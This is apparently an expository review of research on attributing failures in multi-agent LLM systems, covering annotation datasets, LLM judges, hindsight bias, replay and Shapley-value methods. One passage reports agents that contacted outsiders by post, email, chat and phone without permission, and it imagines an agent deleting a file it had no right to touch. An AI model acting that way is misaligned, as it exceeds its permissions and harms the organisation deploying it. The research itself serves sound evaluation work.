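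Another difficulty is that the definition treats the result of the corrected run as fixed, when it can depend on chance. In the log-and-patch example, replacing patch B with patch A leads to success only 80% of the time, so patch B would count as decisive in some reruns and not in others. The definition sets no minimum success rate. A failed run with patch A contains no mistake, because the agent made the better choice and was unlucky. The annotation guideline still required annotators to name an agent when none had made an obvious mistake, with the instruction to "allow for some subjectivity".

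Which step counts as decisive also depends on how much a correction is allowed to change. If a correction could put the answer to the question in the orchestrator's first message, the first step of almost every failed run would be decisive. Jin and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the correction to be feasible, but the annotator still has to decide what the agent could feasibly have done.

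### The earliest-error convention

Suppose one agent copies a wrong date at step 5, and a checking agent approves the resulting wrong answer at step 20. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so both are decisive. The convention selects step 5. This gives every such run a single label and is often sensible, because early errors tend to produce later ones. But nothing in the transcript makes step 5 more responsible than step 20. A developer might prefer to improve the checker, which could then catch other mistakes too.

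Suppose the agent copies a wrong date at step 5 and uses the wrong currency at step 12, and either mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. If one mistake is corrected and the system then continues by itself and repeats the other, the run still fails. Neither step is then decisive, so the annotators must name a step even though there is no earliest decisive error to choose.

The written guideline also doesn't quite match the formula. Annotators first picked the agent that had made the most serious mistake, then labelled that agent's first mistake. For example, the browsing agent might click a wrong link at step 4, recover, and misread the crucial figure at step 30. An annotator who considers the misreading the most serious mistake in the run would choose the browsing agent and then, following the guideline literally, label step 4.

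### How closely models match the annotators

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with three procedures: reading the whole transcript at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly judging which half of the transcript contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time was best for identifying the step with the error, at 14.2%. That procedure stops at the first apparent mistake, so it automatically follows the earliest-error convention.

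These step scores were close to chance. A random guess matches the label in 19.1% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 4.2% of the Magentic-One runs. GPT-4o, given the whole transcript and the correct answer to the question, matched the label in 12.5% and 5.3% of them, respectively.

Some of the failures were counting errors. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o often gave a step number past the end of the transcript. When they numbered the steps for it, its agreement with the labels rose from 15.3% to 40.5% on the CaptainAgent runs and from 6.0% to 20.7% on the Magentic-One runs. The original scores therefore understated how well the model could read a transcript.

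Results from 2026 are much higher. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline in which newer models are prompted without special training. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which has a language model turn the transcript into a graph of subtasks and dependencies and then search backwards for the origin of the error. Jin and colleagues train a small network on a language model's internal activations as it processes the transcript.

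| Source | Method | Step, CaptainAgent | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, CaptainAgent | Agent, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, whole transcript | 12.5% | 5.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5, numbered steps and guideline | 45.8% | 23.6% | 62.4% | 59.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | – | – |
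| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so a single Magentic-One run would change a score by 3.6 points. Results also vary with the set-up. When Jin and colleagues reran CHIEF with a different language model, it matched 39.8% and 24.1% of the step labels, well below Wang and colleagues' figures. Still, a plain prompt to a strong model now does about as well as the specialised methods at naming the step, and agreement on the long runs remains below 40%.

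CHIEF's last stage is called "counterfactual attribution", but it works entirely from the transcript. For example, if a later step corrected an earlier error, CHIEF drops that error as a possible cause of the failure. This is a sensible use of the record, but it doesn't show what a different action would have led to.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to find the labelled step from the internal activations of small open models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier matched 47.6% of the labels on the CaptainAgent runs, while the best of three prompting methods matched 14.3%. They conclude that the model contains more information about the failure than its answers show. A more cautious conclusion is that its activations contain information about which steps the annotators chose, because the classifier learned from their labels. Some of that information could reflect labelling habits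 instead of causes. For instance, always naming the first step matched 16.1% of the CaptainAgent labels in Jin and colleagues' tests.

### Runs with several attempts

Ma and colleagues re-read 29 of the Magentic-One runs, all on GAIA questions, and judged the labels of 14 to be uncertain. Nine of the 14 contained several separate attempts at the task. In five, poor coordination made it unclear which agent was at fault. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

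One run shows why several attempts are a problem for the definition. The agents had to find a particular entry from August 2015 in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures and use it to identify an architectural firm. They made four attempts:

1. The browsing agent scrolled through the archive but did not go to the bottom of the page as instructed. The Who&When label, step 32, is here.
2. The agents tried the archive's calendar. The orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control for the year, which didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated.
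3. They went back to much the same approach as in the first attempt, then proposed working out the address of the page.
4. They began to try this, but the model provider's content filter blocked a request and the run ended.

The run needed only one successful attempt, so better scrolling in the first might have saved it, as might a better search in the second or third. Each attempt can therefore contain its own decisive error, and no single step is responsible for the failure. Annotators who follow the earliest-error convention still name a single step, because they always choose the error in the first attempt.

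The annotators don't seem to have applied the convention consistently either. In another run, they labelled step 51, where the agents ran faulty code in their second attempt. But Ma and colleagues point to a possible error at step 24, in the first attempt, where an agent failed to unzip a file as instructed.

Even some of the 15 labels they accepted are odd descriptions of an agent's mistake. Five mark a step where the content filter blocked a request. The block plainly interfered with the run, but the transcript may contain no bad decision that a more capable agent would have avoided.

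GPT-4o matched 44% of the accepted labels and 24% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-5 matched 53% and 7%. Ma and colleagues conclude that uncertain labels lower the scores. This is likely, but the two groups of runs also differ in difficulty. Several of the uncertain runs had more than 100 steps, while some of the others hit the content filter within the first dozen. Zhang and colleagues found that step accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest transcripts, so length probably explains part of the gap.

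The re-examination also relied on reading transcripts, and it covers 29 of 184 runs, all from the system with the longer transcripts. It is good evidence that experts can reasonably disagree about such runs, but not that half of all the Who&When labels are wrong. Ma and colleagues responded by testing suspected errors directly, editing the step and restarting the system.

### What agreement can establish

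A simple calculation shows how little agreement says about causes when nobody knows how accurate the labels are. Suppose the annotators found the true decisive error in 70% of runs, and a model matches the annotators in 50%. The model's own accuracy could then be anywhere between 20% and 80%:

- At worst, the 30% of runs where the annotators were wrong all fall among the 50% where the model agreed with them. The model is right in only the remaining 20%, if it also misses the true error wherever it disagrees.
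- At best, the annotators were right every time the model agreed with them, which gives 50%. The model was also right in the 30% of runs where the annotators were wrong, for a total of 80%.

The 70% is invented, and Who&When provides no way to estimate the real figure. Better agreement would not necessarily mean better accuracy either. A person and a model may both tend to pick conspicuous steps, such as the refund call in Shah's example, over the decisions that led to them. They would then agree more often but both be wrong.

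Language models also disagree with one another. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, several judge models received the same final response and correct answer but gave different causes for the failure. They saw nothing else from the run, so some disagreement is unsurprising. A majority vote would reduce random differences between judges but would not remove a mistake that most of them share.

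### Sorting failures into types

Some researchers classify what went wrong instead of looking for one responsible step. The best-known scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed from a close reading of 150 transcripts. They then released more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven agent frameworks, along with a language-model annotator. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

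- System design, which includes ignoring the task's instructions and repeating steps.
- Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification.
- Verification, which includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, the first two groups account for about 42% and 37% of the failures in one breakdown. A run can show several failure modes, so the annotator doesn't have to choose just one.

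Readers can apply these categories fairly consistently. *Beyond the Leaderboard* gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 for the human annotation. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites 94% accuracy against expert annotations and a kappa of 0.77 for MAST's language-model annotator. If both figures describe the same decisions, the agreement expected by chance was about 74%, probably because most failure modes are absent from most transcripts, so two readers who usually answer "absent" will often agree. The kappa is still high, but it measures agreement about which patterns are present and can't establish that those patterns caused the failures.

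Finding out whether a pattern matters requires at least a comparison with successful runs, as it did for opening the log. *Ask Your Advisor* applies MAST only to failed runs, so its counts describe the failures but cannot show which modes are more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) does make the comparison for its own agents, and finds that verification failures strongly predict task failure. This link is partly a matter of definition, since one verification mode is approving a wrong output, and a run where that happens will usually fail. For other modes, a hard task may cause both the mode and the failure. An agent stuck on a difficult question may repeat its steps and then fail, though it would have failed without the repetition too.

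The categories also depend on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three MAST modes, including step repetition and loss of the conversation history, apply only to agents that share one process. The paper's own taxonomy, which covers agents that each keep a private context, has no counterpart to these modes.

### The case for reading transcripts

Reading a transcript takes much less computation than running the agent again. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o used about 17,000 tokens to read a whole Magentic-One transcript. Sampling eight continuations from every step of a 50-step run would mean 400 partial runs, each with its own web searches and tool calls. A modest number of transcripts can also reveal the broad kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a taxonomy built from 3,211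 failed runs and reports that random samples of 50 were enough to recover all 17 broader categories, though not all 26 detailed ones.

Many runs cannot be repeated. A website may have changed since the agent visited it, or the agent may have spoken to a customer who can't have the same conversation afresh. The transcript is the only evidence in such cases. Even a run that could be repeated may exist only as a log that a user sent in with a complaint.

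Readers also find conduct that success rates miss. In two of the runs that Ma and colleagues reviewed, the agents had run out of ideas and tried to get help from strangers. One tried to submit a post on a website, and the other tried email, live chat and a phone call. Neither attempt led to success, so measuring its effect on success would probably give a figure near zero. An organisation may still want to know that its agent contacts outsiders without permission, or that it deletes a file it had no right to touch and then completes its task. These are violations whatever the outcome, and someone who knows the rules has to read the action to recognise them.

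A replay also cannot show whether an action was a mistake given what the agent knew, so finding a decisive error takes judgement as well as an experiment.

Finally, a reader can help decide what to test by proposing a suspect step and a plausible correction, since a 50-step run offers far too many possible changes to try them all. The proposed step can be useful even if it isn't exactly the one the annotators chose. Even GPT-4o, reading the whole transcript, came within five steps of the label in 43% of the Magentic-One runs. Over many runs, the browsing agent was judged responsible most often both by the annotators and under all three of Zhang and colleagues' procedures, which gives a developer a place to start. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that studies of how agents fail help practitioners decide what to log, which guardrails to install and where a person should supervise.

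## Experiments that change what the judge is shown

The annotators of Who&When knew that every run they read had failed, and knowing how something ended can change how people judge what came before it. Researchers can measure this effect by giving several judges the same record and varying what they are told about the ending. Psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1970s, and recent studies apply the idea to language models.

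### Hindsight bias in people

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff randomly assigned students in Israel to five groups and gave them all a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as the real one, and three of those four sentences were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the information in the passage.

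| Outcome of the war | Estimate without a report | Estimate by students told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and six versions of the experiment. Reporting the outcome raised the estimate in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was.

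The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. On a seven-point scale, students rated this fact's relevance at an average of 5.78 if they believed the British had won, 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 if they were told no outcome. They gave the fact more weight when it fitted the ending, and a step in a transcript gets narrative credit in the same way.

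In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. In a third experiment, 94 students tried to predict the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and being told the outcome raised their predictions by 8.7 points. Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how much knowing the outcome influences them.

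Researchers have since found hindsight bias in many experiments and real-world settings, including medical diagnosis and labour disputes. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, with average estimates 0.60 standard deviations apart. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also lists two attempts from 2024 and 2025 that failed to reproduce Fischhoff's results. People may also be better at setting an outcome aside than his second experiment suggests. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85% under hindsight instructions. When then asked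 to judge in foresight, they gave it an average of 49.22%.

A higher estimate after the event can be reasonable. Fischhoff describes a judge who has seen four practically identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge has grounds to put their chances in the next such war above 50%. Similarly, a developer who sees a patch fail has learned something about the patch. The error is to believe that the information available beforehand already justified the new estimate.

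### Outcome bias

Outcome bias affects how good a decision seems. Baron and Hershey reported in 1988 that people rate the same decision as worse after a bad result. This differs from hindsight bias, which affects how likely an outcome seems to have been.

Either bias can occur without the other. Suppose the agent in the log-and-patch example applies patch A, the better choice, and it fails, as happens 20% of the time. A reviewer who says the agent should have foreseen a 50% chance of failure is showing hindsight bias. Another reviewer may accept the 20% figure but still mark the choice as a mistake because the patch failed, which is outcome bias. Telling the reviewers the true success rates would correct the hindsight bias but not the outcome bias.

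### Showing a language model the rest of the run

He and colleagues tested whether later information changes which step a language model judge picks out. Their agents did file localization, in which an agent reads a description of a software fault and searches the code for the files that need changing. They collected 499 runs from 12 code repositories and tested the judge on 70 of them, 19 of which were failures.

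The same model judged each run twice with the same rubric, choosing one step each time. In one condition it read the whole run and learned the outcome. In the other it read only the first 60% and did not learn the outcome.

The average position of the step the judge chose, on a scale from 0 (the start of the run) to 1 (the end), was 0.214 with the shorter version and 0.751 with the full one, a shift of 0.537 (confidence interval 0.459 to 0.610). The choice moved later in 59 runs, stayed the same in 10 and moved earlier in one. He and colleagues repeated the test with three judge models on 23 of the runs and found shifts of 0.53, 0.43 and 0.39.

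This kind of test is useful because nobody has to know which step really mattered. The run is the same in both conditions, so apart from random variation, any change in the verdict must come from what the judge read. But because the test doesn't establish which step mattered, it can't show which verdict is closer to the truth.

### How much of the shift is built into the test

He and colleagues abandoned an earlier design that cut each transcript just before the step they had identified through replays. A judge can't choose a step it hasn't read, so a judge shown the full transcript would have chosen a later step even if later information had no influence. They therefore fixed the cut at 60% in advance.

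The new cut no longer depends on the replays, but the judge shown the shorter version still can't choose any step in the last 40% of the run. This alone could explain the direction of the shift. Suppose a judge gives each step a fixed score, whatever it reads afterwards, and chooses the step with the highest score. When it is shown the rest of the run, it either keeps its choice or switches to one of the new steps, so its choice can never move earlier. The count of 59 later choices and one earlier is close to what such a judge could produce.

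The size of the shift is more informative. If the highest scores were spread evenly over the runs, the average choice of this imaginary judge would move by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5, and about 40% of its choices would change. In the experiment, the average moved by 0.537 and 86% of the choices changed. Later information probably influenced the real judge, unless the steps that deserved the highest scores were mostly near the end. That is possible in a search task, where an agent may find the right file only after many attempts.

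The two conditions also differ in both the later steps and the outcome, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the later steps from the effect of seeing the outcome. The shorter version still shows the judge more than the agent knew when it acted, because a judge that picks a step 21% of the way through the run has read up to the 60% mark.

A cleaner test would use Fischhoff's design. Replays from the same prefix sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so a researcher can get two real endings for one step. Judges could rate that step after reading the successful ending, the failed ending or neither. Because every judge would rate the same step, the cut could not influence the result.

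### Collider bias and its rivals

He and colleagues attribute the shift to collider bias, the distortion that comes from judging a step with the outcome and later steps in view. Collider bias explains why the judge's verdict isn't an estimate of the step effect, but not why the judge should choose a later step. In the earlier example of two steps that could each produce success, knowing the outcome gave no reason to favour the second one. He and colleagues predicted the shift towards later steps before running the test, but other explanations would also lead us to expect it.

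Recency may contribute to the difference, since a language model may give more weight to whatever it read last. But a constant preference for late text can't account for the whole difference, because a judge with that preference would also have chosen steps near the end of the shorter version. The judge's average choice there was only about a third of the way through the text it read, compared with three quarters of the way through the full transcript. A judge that always chose the same relative position in its text could shift by at most 0.4.

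Salient evidence late in the run fits the results better. With the full transcript, the judge chose a step that opened or revealed one of the correct files in 90% of runs, although such steps made up only 41% of all steps. Among these steps, it favoured the later ones. A simple rule that always chose the last such step agreed with the judge exactly in 24% of runs, compared with about 5% for a random choice. The judge seems to have favoured places where the answer appeared, although it was not just applying this rule. This preference was clear in two of the three judges and uncertain in the third, so it was less consistent between models than the shift towards later steps.

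A step that reveals the answer may or may not have caused the agent to find it. He and colleagues describe a search that returns nothing and leads the agent to abandon the right directory. No later step visibly uses the empty result, so a reader can easily overlook it, but it may have decided the run's outcome. An agent can also read thousands of words from a file and then do what it would have done without reading it.

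Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the later text. If they added irrelevant steps at the end and the judge still shifted to a later step, the likely reason would be recency or the length of the transcript. If they kept the later steps but removed every mention of the correct files, a smaller shift would suggest that salience contributed. The judge might also choose a later step because the new evidence correctly identifies it as the one that mattered. Testing this requires an independent measure of each step's effect.

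### Why replays could not settle the question

He and colleagues tried to obtain such a measure. They selected 190 prefixes from 38 tasks and restarted the agent repeatedly, using eight continuations for each estimate. They measured the share of the correct files that the agent named, rather than plain success or failure, because the agent had named all the correct files in 94% of the original runs, which left little room for improvement.

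He and colleagues executed 100 actions three more times each and got exactly the same results, so reproducing the environment was not the obstacle. The replays came to 1,901 continuations and took 12.7 hours.

Of the 190 estimated step effects, 5.3% were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. None remained significant after a correction for testing so many steps. At half of the points tested, all the continuations ended with the same score.

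By a rough calculation, the experiment used too few continuations to detect small effects. The variance between continuations averaged 0.034, a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. With eight continuations on each side of a comparison, the difference between the two averages has a typical error of about 9 points. Detecting a true effect of 5 points four times out of five would take about 210 continuations on each side. Testing 190 steps separately would take about 80,000 continuations, or more than three weeks at the speed of the original experiment. Correcting for multiple tests would require even more.

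The steps may therefore have had effects, but mostly ones too small for this experiment to locate. He and colleagues also found that how much the continuations varied depended much more on the task than on the step's position or the tool it used. They conclude that extra replays alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because some tasks are uncertain throughout and others are settled from the start. However, their agent rarely failed, and it only searched for files. Single steps may matter more in tasks where an agent can delete data or commit to a faulty design.

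The replay results are also too weak for disagreement with them to count against the judge. In 97% of runs, the judge chose a different step from the one the replays ranked first. He and colleagues had planned to treat such disagreement as evidence against the judge, but they withdrew this criterion. The replays covered about five points in each run and their ranking was mostly noise, while the judge chose among about 20 steps. The two choices would nearly always differ, even if the judge were right.

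The same paper shows how a step can be easy to predict without measurably affecting the outcome. When an agent turned to something it hadn't visited before, a simple model using only the latest tool output included the right target in its top three guesses 33% of the time, compared with 6% for a model based on the dependencies between files in the code. Agents largely follow up on what they have just read, which helps to predict their next action but doesn't show whether a different action would have changed the result.

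### Faults that leave the final reply unchanged

A judge can also read too little. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) studies this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handles each request correctly, then a program inserts one fault into the run and executes the changed sequence. The test set contains 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Four of these types leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. For instance, the agent may refund the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible.

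A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in these four types. It could not have detected any of them, because the request and reply were identical to those in the correct run. It flagged certain replies whether or not the run was faulty. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct runs that ended in a full refund, so it also flagged many faulty runs that ended the same way.

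Mohammadi therefore takes the rate at which a judge flags faulty runs and subtracts the rate at which it flags the matching correct runs. For the reply-only judge, the difference is zero. When he reran the same prompt with newer software for running the model, the judge's flag rate for these faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and the difference was still zero.

The same model did far better when it read every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. Another experiment varied the text and the instructions separately. The table shows the difference between the flag rates on these 200 faults and on their matching correct runs.

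| What the judge read | Instructed to judge the reply | Instructed to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 points | About 0 points |
| Every step as well | 69 points | 100 points |

The model needed to see the steps, but its instructions also mattered. When it was not told to check each step, it caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy.

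Even when shown every step, the judge did not check everything. One fault type added one of four sentences containing an invented promise to the agent's reply. The judge flagged the sentence that apologised and offered a voucher all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. It approved one run in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record.

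These results come from one artificial environment and small local models, and real faults may be harder to find. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model carry out 60 support tasks itself. A rule-based check found that the agent had stopped too early in 13 of the runs. The judge that checked every step caught only six of these faults.

Many of the inserted faults also had no effect on the outcome. In 125 of the 200 cases with an unchanged reply, the customer still received the right refund or referral. A judge that flags a skipped eligibility check in such a run has found a real violation, but not a cause of failure.

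### The cost of hiding the outcome

One remedy for hindsight effects is to hide the outcome from the judge, so that it can't mark patch A as a mistake merely because the run failed. He and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because they hid the later steps along with the outcome. Later steps often reveal the outcome, for example when the agent reports that all the tests have passed.

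Hiding the later steps from the judge as well removes useful evidence. Suppose an agent writes code at step 5 that reads the first number in a date as the day, although the data file puts the month first. The code looks sensible, and many dates are valid either way. At step 12, the program stops with an error message at a date with 25 in second place, because there is no 25th month. A judge that reads only to step 5 will probably approve the code. Using the later message is not a bias, because the error was already in the code at step 5. Whether the agent should have known better is a separate question that depends on whether it had seen the file's date format by then.

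By contrast, an error message caused by a website outage doesn't show that sending the request was a mistake. In both cases the error message appears after the step, so a rule based only on timing will either discard the useful message or let in the misleading one.

Evidence from written answers also suggests that withholding material can make judges less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges whether a source supported particular claims. Three judge models had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source, where 50% is chance, and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The most expensive model without the source was less accurate than the cheapest model with it.

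The harm can grow when a system acts on the judge's feedback. In a test of instruction following, a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that had not read the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When told to revise without any comments, the model met 87%.

Showing a judge extra material can also make its judgements worse, even when the material is accurate. In a test on news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary to the original article removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had provided. This is probably because an article can have many acceptable summaries, and a reference makes legitimate differences look like errors. The test did not cover judgements of agents' steps, but a known outcome could have a similar effect if it leads a judge to penalise every decision that doesn't resemble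 a successful run.

What to hide from the judge therefore depends on the label's purpose. A judge should read only the prefix and the action when deciding whether an action was reasonable at the time, but should be allowed to use later observations when deciding whether a piece of code or a statement was wrong. The verdict does not measure the step effect, whether or not the judge sees the ending.

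A developer could combine the first two judgements. The judge would first record a verdict on each step from its prefix. It would then read the rest of the run and could change a verdict only by citing a later observation that exposes an error already present at that step. Keeping both verdicts would show how often the rest of the run changed a verdict and why. None of these experiments tests this procedure, which would need much more computation than reading the transcript once. For a run of 50 equally long steps, reading each step with its own prefix means processing about 25 times as much text, although software that reuses earlier computation can reduce this work.

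## Tests in which the cause is known in advance

He and colleagues could not tell whether their judge or their replays had found the right step, because nobody knew which step that was. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the cause beforehand. Some write a tiny artificial system and choose its causes, so that they can compare a method's estimates with exact values. Others insert an error into a real run that had succeeded, and use the resulting failure, whose cause they know, to test models that read transcripts.

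### Redrawing a step with Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, changes something at one step, lets the agent continue several times and records how often the run ends badly. It offers five changes:

- Redraw the action from the agent's own policy.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace the observation that came back, such as a search result.
- Edit the history that the agent reads.
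- Switch to a different model from that step onwards.

Shah looks for the step responsible for a failure by resampling each action in turn while keeping all the earlier ones. The agent's policy stays the same, so any change in the ending comes from the resampling. The effect of a step is the difference between the rate of bad endings after resampling and the recorded ending, given with a confidence interval.

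An early step with no effect of its own can still show a large one, because redrawing it also redraws the decisive step. Shah therefore looks for the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. Redrawing any later step does not detectably change the ending. In the refund example, redrawing the decision can still produce a refusal but redrawing the refund call cannot, so the decision is the point of commitment.

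Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step system in which the middle step determines the result. The method identified the middle step, and redrawing the last step had no significant effect. This confirms that the code works as intended, but only in a simple case where one step matters.

### Failures that need two errors

Suppose a run fails only if one agent copies a wrong date and a second agent fails to notice. Each error has a 30% chance of occurring, and both occurred in the recorded run. The failure rate is 100% if both errors are kept, 30% if a developer reruns only one step, and 9% if the developer reruns both.

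How much blame each error gets depends on the treatment of the other one:

| Treatment of the other step | Failure rate with this error kept | Failure rate with this step redrawn | Blame for this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its error | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| Redraw it | 30% | 9% | 21 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | – | – | 45.5 points |

As the errors become rarer, the blame for each one approaches either full or zero. If each error has a 1% chance, the blame for one is 99 points when the developer keeps the other error and about 1 point when the developer redraws the other step. Neither figure describes a failure for which the two errors are equally responsible.

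Li, Lee and Bareinboim used the Shapley value to divide a reward among steps. It averages each step's effect over the orders in which a developer could redraw the steps. Here it gives each error 45.5 percentage points, and together these account for the whole 91-point difference between the 100% failure rate with both errors and the 9% rate without them.

These figures correspond to Shah's second artificial system, where the exact total is 0.91. He estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third step that did nothing, for a total of 0.909. The single-step method overcounted on the same system. In the date example, redrawing the first step also redraws the second and so lowers the failure rate by 91 points, while redrawing only the second lowers it by 70. These reductions add up to 161 points, although only 91 are available.

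Shapley values also help when either error alone would ruin the run, so that neither counts as decisive. With the same 30% chances, the failure rate is 100% if at least one error stays and 51% if the developer redraws both steps. Each error gets half the difference, or 24.5 points.

The calculation needs many runs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. Shah samples random orders of the steps, pairs each with its reverse and stops when the budget runs out. He also reruns a combination each time it recurs, because reusing the old result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

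### Mahale's four-step chain

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, asks what a company would have to record so that somebody could later establish which step caused an agent's decision. To test the methods for doing this, he built a chain of four steps, each with a value of 0 or 1:

1. An inert step takes either value with equal probability, and nothing later depends on it.
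2. A retrieval, in which the agent looks something up, also takes either value with equal probability.
3. Another inert step does the same, again with no consequences.
4. A tool call copies the value of the retrieval with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise.

The outcome is

score = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

The retrieval is the decisive step because it affects the score directly and also largely determines the tool call. In the recorded run, the retrieval and the tool call both had the value 1, so the score was 1.

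Before running any code, Mahale calculated by hand the effect of redrawing each step. In the table, each total effect is the average score after the redraw minus the recorded score of 1. A negative figure means the recorded action scored higher than a fresh draw would on average.

| Step | Total effect, later steps redrawn | Total effect, common random numbers | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
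| Early inert step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Late inert step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

When the later steps are redrawn too, the early inert step gets the same score as the retrieval. Redrawing the inert step also redraws the retrieval, which is 1 only half of the time, so the average score falls to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same average. The late inert step matches the tool call for the same reason. Mahale proves that the two scores in each pair are equal on every possible run of this chain, so neither extra runs nor a higher threshold could separate them.

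### Reusing the random draws

Common random numbers are a standard simulation technique in which two runs share the same random draws and differ only in the step under test. In the chain, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for the tool call, which copies the retrieval if the number is below 0.9. The number in the recorded run was 0.77, so if the computer reuses it after a change to an earlier step, the tool call will again copy the retrieval.

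This method distinguishes the retrieval from the early inert step. Redrawing the inert step leaves the retrieval's value unchanged, so the tool call copies the same value, the score stays at 1 and the effect is zero. Redrawing the retrieval gives a 0 half of the time. The tool call then copies the 0 and the score falls to 0, so the average effect is −0.50.

Factual reruns would also separate them. If a developer repeats the inert step's original action and lets the chain continue, the average score is 0.5, the same as after redrawing it, so the effect is zero. Repeating the retrieval's original action gives an average of 0.95, and redrawing it gives 0.5, so the effect is −0.45. This comparison takes extra runs but does not require controlling the random draws.

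### When the decisive step scores zero

With common random numbers, an inert step always scores zero, but so can a step that isn't inert. Suppose the random number for the tool call is 0.95, which makes the tool call do the opposite of the retrieval. One of them is then 1 and the other is 0, so the outcome score is 0.5 whatever the retrieval does. The retrieval therefore has a total effect of zero, although it counts directly towards the outcome score and determines the tool call.

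In 20,000 simulated runs, Mahale found that the tool call reversed the retrieval 9.7% of the time. He computed the effects for 18 such runs, and the retrieval scored zero in all of them. The comparison with freshly drawn later steps also gives zero, because the recorded score of 0.5 equals the average.

The cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight in the score. When Mahale tried five other weightings, the retrieval never scored exactly zero. But with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the size of the retrieval's effect is 0.1 on runs with a reversal and 0.5 on the others, so a developer who looked at a single run with a reversal would still underestimate it.

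On these runs, factual reruns would still give 0.45 for the retrieval's effect, because they average over the randomness in the tool call. This is the choice's expected effect at the time the agent made it. Using common random numbers instead measures the difference the choice made given the random draws in that particular run. Mahale concludes that a useful record must include those draws, so that a reader can tell an inert step from a cancellation.

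### Two answers to "which step caused it?"

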